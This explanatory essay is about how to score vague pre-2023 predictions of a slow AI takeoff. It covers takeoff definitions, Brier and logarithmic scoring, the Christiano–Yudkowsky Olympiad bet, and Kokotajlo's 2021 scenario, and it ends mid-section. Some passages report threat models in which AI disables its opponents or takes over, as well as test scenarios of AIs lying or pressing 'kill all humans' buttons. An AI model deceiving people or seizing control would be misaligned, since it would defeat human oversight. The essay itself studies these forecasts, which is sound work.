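# How to score vague predictions about a slow AI takeoff

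## What slow takeoff was expected to bring, and what makes a prediction scorable

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In a *slow takeoff*, the rise is gradual, and weaker systems change the world before the most powerful ones exist. In a *fast takeoff*, the rise is so quick that little changes beforehand. Before 2023, many writers on AI risk expected a slow takeoff and drew practical conclusions from it, for example that accidents with weak systems would alert people to the danger, or that governments would have time to act. They seldom attached a date or a probability. To score their predictions, we first have to work out what outcomes would have counted against them.

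### How "slow" came to mean "gradual"

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. He measured from when a machine roughly matches an adult human in general ability to when a machine far exceeds all of humanity combined. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists his categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, but saw that it would give people the most opportunity to respond politically, by training new experts, trying one approach after another and negotiating treaties.

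Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, used different cutoffs, counting years or decades as slow and months, weeks or days as fast. They would call a three-year takeoff slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, also noted that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened at all are generally ambiguous.

A bigger change came in 2018, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff by the pattern of economic growth, with world output doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. This definition doesn't specify how long the whole takeoff lasts. Christiano also wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate between the two, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer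 in fast takeoff, called that phrasing disingenuous. He argued that the impact comes sooner only relative to when superintelligence comes within reach. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, as counted from 2021.

In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Matthew Barnett wanted to replace the word "slow" with "continuous", meaning that AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress, with no single project getting far ahead of the rest. Barnett's example was generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. In 2014 they made crude black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they made nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper improved a little on the one before, but the whole change took only four years. Barnett thought the calendar time from human-level AI to superintelligence mattered less than whether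 some project would jump ahead of the trend, which this literature calls a *discontinuity*.

A gradual takeoff could be quicker than a sudden one. Raemon argued in the LessWrong post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* that if useful AI arrives early, people use it to build better AI, whereas in a sudden takeoff that help comes only near the end. Raemon asked people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and feared that policymakers would take "slow" to mean they had many years. One commenter doubted that any pair of words would work, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another.

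Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a "slow" takeoff that lasts only a few years. Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress centers on computing power, predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. Davidson too considers "slow" a misnomer. Bostrom counts takeoff only from human-level AI, so by his definition much of those three years would come before the takeoff began.

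So the strength of a prediction can depend on what "slow" means. "In a slow takeoff, governments will have time" is a much bolder claim if slow means three years than if it means thirty.

### The conclusions people drew

Four strategic conclusions recur in this literature:

- Warning shots will occur: AI will do visible harm or cause visible alarm, short of catastrophe, before any AI can cause a catastrophe.
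- Governments will have time to respond, because the most dangerous systems will arrive only after a period of obvious change.
- People will learn from weaker systems how to make stronger ones safe.
- AI will have wide economic effects before the most powerful AI exists.

The hope of learning from weaker systems had the most detailed arguments behind it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called early safety work nearsighted, since nobody yet knew what form advanced AI would take. They argued that in a slow takeoff researchers would see the threat more clearly and could direct their work at it, which might make that work several times more valuable. Barnett imagined developers noticing that a system pursued the wrong goal and shutting it down. Each new system would be only slightly better than its predecessors, including those monitoring it, so a failure would look more like a bad product launch than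 a sudden seizure of power.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected concern to spread among governments and the public until support for safety work matched or exceeded support for work on climate change, with perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* adds that a dangerous project would be easier to spot in a slow takeoff, so outsiders might have time to impose controls on it.

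The two camps disagree most sharply about economic growth. Christiano described fast takeoff as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000%, with no period of 30% growth in between. Yudkowsky did not recognize even that as his view, and expected growth to stay near 5% until AI abruptly killed everyone. He reasoned in part that a system with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the effect. He argued that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance.

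Some people who took slow takeoff seriously doubted that it would bring all these benefits. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a 2020 essay, treats covid-19 as a trial run. People had earlier outbreaks to learn from, warning signs, and a chance to agree early that the problem was serious. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, but most neither stocked up on protective equipment nor built up testing. As late as March 2020, people were still comparing the virus to the flu. A later addition to the essay is a little more hopeful because governments seem to have reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. A related worry, from *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, is that people may come to dismiss all warnings as alarmist if AI grows steadily more capable and no disaster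 follows.

These doubts matter for scoring because they separate claims that readers tend to conflate. Governments may have time and not use it, and a warning shot may occur without anyone heeding it. A scorer who marks a prediction of time or a warning shot wrong because nobody acted on it is scoring a claim that the forecaster never made.

### What "warning shots will occur" leaves out

A *scorable prediction* has a defined event, a deadline, a probability, and an agreed way of judging the outcome. For example, "Warning shots will occur" is not scorable because it has none of these.

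A scorable prediction first needs a clearly defined event. Writers disagree about which incidents count as warning shots and how much harm they must do, and without a definition a believer can nearly always find something that fits. Yudkowsky made this point about the wider claim that weaker versions precede powerful ones. Before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, there was a pile of uranium that was almost critical, but it was the same pile an hour earlier. Yudkowsky predicted that after any fast takeoff, too, somebody would look back and find systems that had foreshadowed it. A prediction earns no credit for coming true if every possible history would confirm it, so the event has to be something that might well not have happened.

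The claim has a deadline but no calendar date, since a warning shot must come before the catastrophe it warns of. After a year without a warning shot, a believer can say that one is still to come. The claim fails for certain only if a catastrophe happens without one, and that catastrophe may leave no survivors to score the claim.

A prediction that something "will" happen could express 99% confidence or 65%. Softer wording is no more precise. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* rates slow takeoff as "on the whole likelier to lead to good outcomes". This honestly states a lean, but it fits almost any probability above one half, so neither a good outcome nor a bad one would show much about whether it was right.

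A prediction also needs a neutral judge, because the people who made it have an interest in finding it true and their opponents have an interest in finding it false. The pandemic essay predicted that skeptics would keep dismissing each advance as not real AI, and they could dismiss incidents in the same way. The solution is to write down *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding whether the event happened, and give them to someone with no stake in the answer.

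With all four parts in place, the claim might read, "By December 31, 2026, an AI system in commercial or public use will cause at least one death or $10 million of damage through actions its operators neither ordered nor wanted, according to a court or an official inquiry. The probability is 90%. Three people who have not seen the original text will decide by majority whether this happened."

The figures are illustrative, and changing any of them changes the claim. With $1 billion instead of $10 million, the same writer might give a probability of 40%. Someone who thinks of warning shots as alarming but harmless behavior would reject the damage clause. The rewritten sentence is easy to score, but it is fair to the writer only to the extent that it keeps what the writer meant.

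### Two ways to compute a score

Once a claim has a probability and an outcome, a formula can turn the two into a number. The *Brier score*, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the predictions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability stated for prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability to a warning shot of the kind just defined. The score for that prediction is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline to beat.

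The *logarithmic score* depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ [oᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Only one of the two terms in the brackets counts for each prediction, because the other is multiplied by zero. Lower is again better because of the minus sign in front, but some writers leave the sign out, which makes higher better. If the 90% forecast comes true, the score is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If it fails, the score is −ln 0.1, or about 2.303, because the forecaster gave only 10% to what happened. A forecaster who always says 50% scores about 0.693.

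The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. When a forecast fails, raising its stated probability from 90% to 99% increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic score, from 2.303 to 4.605. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite. A writer who used "will" to mean absolute certainty could therefore have an infinite overall logarithmic score after one failed forecast.

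Both formulas reward forecasters for stating what they really believe. Suppose the forecaster's real belief is q and the stated probability is p. By the forecaster's own lights the event happens with probability q, so the Brier score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p. The term (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so stating a probability higher or lower than q makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%, which is the same score they would expect from saying 50%. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is zero only at p = q, which is again the minimum. For the same person, saying 70% gives an expected score of about 0.61, and saying 90% gives about 0.76.

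Some plausible formulas reward exaggeration. If the score were the plain gap between probability and outcome, without the square, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and a better score, 0.30, for saying 100%. Statisticians call a rule *strictly proper* if forecasters can get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

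A scoring rule encourages honesty only in forecasters who know about it when they choose their probabilities. People writing about slow takeoff in the 2010s gave no probabilities and didn't expect to be scored. Someone else now has to assign the probabilities, after much of the outcome is known, so even a correctly calculated score can rest on a number chosen to make those writers look good or bad.

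Because of that danger, the scorer works in a fixed order. The scorer first collects the claim in its original words, with its date and its author's definition of takeoff. The scorer then settles the wording of the event, the deadline and the probability before anyone looks up what happened. Judges decide whether the event occurred, using only the resolution criteria. Next, the scorer sets aside claims whose deadline has not passed, since the event may still happen, and claims that depend on a condition. For example, "If takeoff is slow, there will be warning shots" is not a prediction about a world in which takeoff is fast. Finally, the scorer computes a score for the remaining claims.

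## Which claims made before 2023 were precise enough to check

Someone has to choose which claims to score, and a biased choice can determine the result. In 2021 Paul Christiano expected investment in AI to grow enormously well before superintelligence, which looks good in 2026. He also expected Nvidia to lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, and he gave only an 8% chance to a mathematical feat that AI then achieved. An admirer could score only the first claim, and a critic only the other two, while still quoting him accurately.

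### How to collect the claims

The scorer should set the rules for which claims to include before checking which ones came true. December 31, 2022 is a sensible cut-off date. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a month earlier, and people who wrote after that could see how the public, investors and politicians reacted to a capable AI system.

The scorer copies each claim word for word, with its author and date, from the earliest version available, because even small edits can change how a claim is read. On the prediction site Manifold, the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had "by 2025" in its title until July 2024, when an editor changed it to "by the end of 2025" for clarity. Some traders could reasonably have read the old title as excluding 2025.

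An author's later explanations of a prediction should be dated separately from the prediction. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) told a story about AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, later commented that in his unfinished sequel AI takes over in 2027. He thought many readers who expected advanced AI to be 20 years away had found the story plausible without noticing where it led. The comment helps show what he meant, but the takeover is not a claim in the original text, so it should not count for or against that text.

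The scorer then takes every claim in a text, including dull ones such as "The hype is building", and splits long sentences into separate claims. For example, Kokotajlo put the size, cost, training time and chip consumption of the largest models of 2023 into a single sentence. Counted as one claim, that sentence would fail if any of its four parts failed.

The collection includes both sides of each dispute, even when one side made few checkable claims. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky kept describing his opponents as surprised by events, and said that anyone who does this must be making some prediction of his own. Yudkowsky answered that OpenAI's programming model Codex should show various jumps in ability over the years and attract some imitators, but he gave no sizes or dates. A scorer should record such gaps, since a writer who made no checkable claims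 has neither errors nor successes to count.

### Four grades of precision

The collected claims fall into four grades, depending on how much a scorer would have to add:

- **Event, date and probability.** The claim can go straight into a scoring formula.
- **Event and probability.** There is no deadline, so the claim may stay open indefinitely.
- **Event only.** An observer could tell, at least roughly, whether the event happened, but the writer gave no odds. Claims with a year but no odds belong in this grade too, because no formula can score them until a reader supplies a number.
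- **Slogan.** The writer did not say what event would make the claim true.

| Grade | Claim | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event, date and probability | An AI wins gold at a Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Christiano (8%), Yudkowsky (16%) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Event, date and probability | An AI solves the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads | Christiano (4%) | OpenAI's and Google's gold-winning systems both missed problem 6 in 2025 |
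| Event and probability | World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Christiano (70%), Kokotajlo (15%), Yudkowsky (far below 30%) | Undecided |
| Event only | World output grows 10% in one year before any AI catastrophe | Christiano ("very likely") | Has not happened; no deadline |
| Event only | The US and China fight over chips with export controls in 2024 | Kokotajlo | The US imposed controls in 2022 |
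| Event only | No obvious warning shots from deceptive AI in 2024 | Kokotajlo | Depends on "obvious" |
| Slogan | When very powerful AI arrives, "probably everyone is already freaking out" | Christiano | No agreed test |
| Slogan | Governments will have time to respond | Many writers | No agreed test |

The top grade contains two predictions about a school mathematics contest and nothing about warning shots, governments or the economy. A few other texts from before 2023 attached numbers to these subjects, including a 2020 discussion thread on warning shots and a 2022 forecasting tournament. Nate Soares's 2022 post on warning shots is mainly about what would follow one.

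### Christiano's output-doubling test

Christiano's 2018 test uses world economic output, which statisticians measure. By this test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period before the first year in which it doubles. When he and Yudkowsky talked in 2021, the world economy was growing by 3% to 4% a year. At 3.5%, output takes about 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, more than five times that rate.

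Christiano originally gave fast takeoff a 30% chance by this definition, which leaves 70% for slow takeoff. Kokotajlo gave fast takeoff about 85% by the same definition, but 70% if he could use the word in its intuitive sense. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, described Yudkowsky as thinking slow takeoff "far less than 30% likely", and Yudkowsky confirmed this. Bensinger explained that slow takeoff requires too many things to go right: somebody must build AI that can double the economy but doesn't lead to superintelligence within four years, companies must use it across many industries, and regulators must let them.

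Kokotajlo also objected to using economic output at all. He cared about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. New technology raises output only after people deploy it widely, which takes time, and an AI might need much less time to disable its opponents. He cited European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly its ancient trend. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

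He preferred to define slow takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, such as whether there are warning shots, whether people are aware of the risk, and whether several groups have powerful AI. He admitted that this definition had no precise resolution criteria, but he thought it better to work on sharpening it than to settle for a precise definition of the wrong thing. His argument about what matters is fair, but his definition leaves a scorer with more to define. It also points to a limit of Christiano's test, since even a clear result on output would not show whether governments had time or whether anyone saw a warning.

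Another objection is that a slow takeoff might still look fast in the growth figures. If AI ran only part of the economy, that part could grow quickly and steadily for years while remaining too small to affect the total, and then overtake the rest almost at once.

Christiano replied with some arithmetic. Suppose that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1 and AI output at A, and let AI output triple every year. Total output grows in one year from 1 + A to 1 + 3A. This is a doubling when

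1 + 3A = 2(1 + A), which gives A = 1.

The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI produces as much as people do and total output is 2. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and total output was about 1.01. Total output almost doubles over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output takes it past a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output quadruples every year, the equation becomes 1 + 4A = 2(1 + A), and the one-year doubling begins when A = 1/2. Total output has then risen by only about half in the preceding four years, or by about two thirds if the human part grows by 3% a year. Both are less than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. Under these assumptions, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is a rough tripling of AI output each year.

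Christiano thought that AI output was already growing faster than that. He still saw several reasons why takeoff might be slower than the simple model implies, mainly that people and AI produce more together than separately. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff to between 40% and 50%, but most of that was for scenarios close to the line between fast and slow, and he gave an abrupt leap less than 10%. A takeoff that only just qualified as fast would therefore fit much of what he had in mind, and a scorer should not count it as a win for Yudkowsky's view.

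The test is undecided because neither doubling has happened, and it has no deadline. The wording also doesn't settle how to score some outcomes. Yudkowsky was willing to argue against a four-year doubling if an AI consuming the solar system within days would count as the first one-year doubling, but then nobody would be left to measure output. Bensinger assumed that the claim requires a one-year doubling to happen at some point. Someone else could say that a four-year doubling is enough, even if output never doubles in a year. Christiano expected some measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending largely on how they value AI research. Anyone who wants to score the test has to choose a measure now, before anyone knows which side it will favor.

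### The 2021 exchange and the Olympiad bet

Christiano began his conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021 by offering to put bets about 2025 on the record. Two hours later they had not agreed on any, although both seemed willing.

Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions were hard to check because they come true only as the world ends. Christiano proposed a bet on whether the world economy would grow 10% in a single year before then, but immediately saw that Yudkowsky could not win until the world was ending. Yudkowsky also wanted to exclude any year of 10% growth that was only recovery from a pandemic.

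Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about how much money AI would make than either had assumed. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep even very capable AI out of most of the economy, so he did not predict that some company would suddenly earn a fortune from it. Christiano concluded that this removed most of the easy bets, because income was the only general measure they had of whether an AI advance was a big deal.

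Christiano and Yudkowsky also could not agree on how to measure technical progress. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of spending. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of "real actual AI progress" would even be.

Two ideas about Codex were more specific and came closer to being checkable. Christiano guessed that it would quickly reach an annual income somewhere below $10 million, then double that each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two years. They considered betting on whether its income would rise smoothly or in jumps, but had no way to quantify "jumpy". Yudkowsky added that competition could hold down a company's earnings even as its product became far more valuable.

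Christiano predicted that Nvidia could not maintain its large markup on AI chips and that its shares would do worse than those of other AI-exposed companies. Yudkowsky did not take the opposite position, but said a correct call on relative share prices should impress people if Christiano named the other companies in advance. They discussed the chipmaker TSMC as a comparison but did not agree on a list of companies or a time period. Christiano said he had made the same investment the year before and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%.

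Two months later, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a usable disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which top school pupils try to solve six problems over two days. Christiano's February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, but his rule switched to problem 3 depending on the branches of mathematics involved.

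Even these terms needed clarification. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had referred to an AI that existed before the Olympiad in July. Christiano later said he would have given about a 10% chance if an AI had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems. The original challenge also required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky had dismissed that requirement as a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and the bet did not include it.

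Before the 2025 contest, Christiano published detailed rules for conceding. The AI had to solve enough problems completely to earn gold, with no partial credit, and had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. It could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or run a hundred attempts and report the best. If the AI attempted the problems more than a week after the contest, Christiano would be less willing to assume that nobody had adjusted it.

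*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) quotes an announcement that an experimental OpenAI model solved problems 1 to 5 in July 2025 and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) reports that Google's system officially achieved the same score on the same five problems. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and the Manifold question resolved to yes. OpenAI did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months, so a judge who insisted on the original publication rule would have rejected OpenAI's result.

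Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Their Brier scores on this one prediction are 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so Christiano had agreed to give him one "bit" of credit, a factor of two, if an AI won gold. If none had, Christiano would have received a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

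A commenter thought even a factor of two was far too much for a question neither man had put much effort into, and suggested 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much. By his account, he first thought a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate within the same week after looking at some past problems and medal thresholds. No new progress in AI prompted the change, so part of his error was about how hard Olympiad problems are.

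Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than slow, smooth improvement in models. In the same post he warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving. The bet also couldn't test his expectation of heavy investment in economically important AI.

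Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The medal therefore depended partly on the luck of that year's problems. Believers in slow takeoff were also not the only ones surprised by it. The OpenAI researcher who announced the result had predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would score just 30% on MATH, an easier set of competition problems, and had thought everyone else too optimistic. The bet is good evidence that Christiano underestimated AI progress in mathematics, but it justifies at most a small update about takeoff, and a smaller one than he promised.

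A LessWrong user who reread part of the September conversation after the Olympiad result judged that Christiano looked "mildly better" than Yudkowsky overall. Christiano had expected larger revenues, investment and effects on the world before human-level AI, and smoother progress in programming. The same user thought Christiano had been wrong about Nvidia and gave the Olympiad bet to Yudkowsky. The user found the comparison difficult, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. This was a quick impression of part of the text by someone who knew the outcomes, so it is more useful for finding claims to score than for judging who predicted better.

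### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's 2021 story has many more checkable claims. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He gave no probabilities and expected reality to diverge quickly from the story. He asked anyone who later criticized him for its errors to show something they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. A scorer can check how many of the claims came true and whether other writers of the time did better, but can't treat each sentence as a confident forecast.

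*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (Spicer, 2025) graded 35 claims about the first three years. Each claim scored 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right.

| Year | Claims graded | Wrong | Partly right or ambiguous | Right (share of the year's claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 (78%) |
| 2023 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 (50%) |
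| 2024 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 (44%) |
| All | 35 | 7 | 9 | 19 (54%) |

The share of clearly correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected in a story where each year builds on the last. Spicer also rated the claims' difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The most impressive hits included the predictions that AI revenue would cover training costs within about a year and that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The worst misses included the predictions that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because of many new factories and that hype would fade as the growth in chatbot users slowed.

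These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, with a few quick searches. He changed some after showing them to the forecaster Eli Lifland, who did not review them all. The difficulty ratings date from 2025, when it was already hard to recall what had seemed obvious in 2021. Spicer's impression that the technical claims did better than the claims about society matters more here, because the strategic conclusions people drew from slow takeoff are mostly about society.

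Kokotajlo reviewed his own essay in an interview with the journalist Clara Collier. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo was pleased that he had predicted about when AI agents and assistants would arrive. He thought he had slightly underestimated how many people would use AI, because he had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 and now put the actual number in the billions. He felt he had been too optimistic about chip factories, but said his claims were "insufficiently quantitative" to tell by how much.

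*What 2026 Looks Like* predicted some events correctly but got their dates wrong. It put US restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI beating people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that both happened in late 2022. Both predictions are correct if the event had to happen by the stated year, but wrong if it had to happen in that year. The essay describes what each year is like, which fits either reading, so the choice between these rules alone could noticeably change the total score.

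AI propaganda was the largest social prediction, and it is hard to grade. Kokotajlo described increasingly effective persuasion and censorship that would divide the internet into ideological territories by 2026. Astral Codex Ten counts the rise in propaganda as a miss, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". But he also said the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realizing it, because those who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. The claim about the internet dividing can be graded as wrong because such a division would be visible, but the claim about persuasion can't be graded unless somebody finds a way to measure its strength.

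His claim about warning shots has a different problem, undefined terms. In his scenario for 2024, AI systems do nothing cleverly deceptive, "so there aren't any obvious alignment warning shots". A judge would need to know how clever a deception must be to count, and to whom a warning shot must be obvious. The AI model Spicer used to extract the predictions missed this one, perhaps because a sentence about what does not happen is easy to overlook. For 2025, Kokotajlo predicted that researchers would catch AIs lying or pressing "kill all humans" buttons in contrived tests, but that people would not be shocked because other tests gave opposite results. Collier agreed that researchers had run such tests in 2025 and that people had argued about the confusing results, but whether people were shocked is still a matter of opinion.

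Numerical predictions let readers see how far off a forecast was, which a count of hits and misses can't show. Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, contains many measurable predictions, though he and several coauthors published it in 2025, after the cut-off. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

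The 2021 essay also has some of the few dated claims about how governments would respond to AI. Besides chip controls in 2024, Kokotajlo predicted that by 2026 various countries would have rules against AI propaganda, but that these would be "patchwork" and often poorly enforced. He also expected the United States and many other Western governments to be gridlocked, because their politicians were shaped by the same polluted information. He gave none of these claims a probability. The chip controls are easy to verify, but almost any set of national laws could be called a patchwork, and he did not say how little a government must do to count as gridlocked.

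Yudkowsky expected regulators to block most economic uses of AI, but he gave no date or probability. Neither he nor Christiano gave a probability for what any government would do about AI risk by a given year. Other writers may have done so, but the central texts of this debate contain almost no claims about government response that specify an event, a date and a probability. The belief that governments will have time to respond was among the most important conclusions people drew from slow takeoff, and a scorer has to supply nearly all the details needed to test it.

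## Turning the wording into an event and a probability

A scorer who fills in missing details can easily end up scoring their own claim instead of the forecaster's. To reduce this risk, the scorer defines the event so fully that judges don't have to interpret it, and has independent readers of the original text assign the probability.

### Writing down the event

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, tests a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future and checking whether they could answer it without first asking what it means. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who suggest forecasting questions, illustrates this *clairvoyance test* with "Will the US decline as a world power?" A clairvoyant could list every future battle, treaty and growth figure and still have to ask what counts as decline. The prediction "AI will have wide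 economic effects" fails the test for the same reason.

Even plain wording can refer to several different events. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand to London". That could mean Waymo issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these events may happen months apart.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, turned vague passages from US intelligence reports into questions for a prediction market, where people trade shares in possible outcomes. They illustrate the process with an invented passage about a country "at risk of widespread internal violence". The question was whether two named groups would have a lethal confrontation, defined as at least 100 deaths within a week and at least ten on each side, before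 January 1, 2014. The market's administrators would settle it using BBC News, Reuters, The Economist or two independent reports. If the answer was still disputed, they could ask outside experts or declare the question void.

The claim about the economy also needs a threshold, a deadline, a named source and a fallback judge. A scorer might ask whether the Congressional Budget Office will estimate that AI added at least half a percentage point to US economic growth in any year up to 2026. If the office publishes no estimate, three economists who have not read the original claim decide by majority.

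Half a point is only one reading of "wide", so the scorer also writes a lenient version with a threshold of 0.1 points and a strict one with 2 points. If all three get the same verdict, the threshold made no difference. If only the lenient version came true, the scorer says so, so that nobody can quietly pick the version that suits them. Readers give each version its own probability. Anything that satisfies the strict version also satisfies the other two, so giving the strict version the highest probability is a mistake.

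A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still go wrong. *Best practices for question writing* describes several ways:

- **An accident satisfies the wording.** A question about loss of life in the South China Sea, a contested region, would resolve to yes if a battleship ran over a fishing boat.
- **Something irrelevant decides the answer.** The date of the first superhuman player of the video game Angry Birds may depend on whether anyone bothers to build one, and not on how hard the game is for AI.
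- **The threshold is in the wrong place.** AI might be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before it can do 100%, because of a few odd occupations that nobody cares about.
- **The rules omit a likely case.** If software transcribes speech better than people in some fields and worse in most others, has it beaten them?

The scorer can catch many of these problems by imagining, for each version, a case where the event happens but the original writer wouldn't think the prediction was right, and a case where the event doesn't happen but the writer still would.

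### Several questions for one vague claim

Better wording cannot remove every mismatch, because the easiest questions to settle are often not the ones people care about. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls this a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Growth figures are rigorous, but they could barely change even if AI upended several professions.

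Their remedy is a cluster of precise questions. Each should correlate strongly with the outcome of interest but weakly with the other questions, so that it adds new information. For wide economic effects, a cluster might cover growth, the share of companies using AI, employment in a few named occupations and the revenue of AI developers.

Karger and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a question belongs in the cluster. Forecasters estimate the probability of the larger outcome twice, once assuming the answer to the question is yes and once assuming it is no. The *evidence ratio* is the gap between the two average estimates, divided by the typical spread among forecasters. In their illustration, the chance of world growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI does well on a programming test by 2030, and 10% if it does not. The chance is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the 2030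 World Series, so the baseball question has a ratio of zero.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues applied a similar idea in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters, and obtained 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk.

Choosing which questions to use to score an old claim is as open to bias as choosing which claims to score. The scorer should therefore have someone else propose the questions from the original text alone, and should report the result for every question.

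### How a bet about AI pictures went wrong

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor that AI image generators would master *compositionality* by June 2025. Compositionality means putting the right objects in the right relation to one another, such as a key in the beak of a raven on somebody's shoulder. Under the terms of the bet, an AI had to depict every element accurately for at least three of five complicated prompts. Alexander (2025) describes the outcome in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

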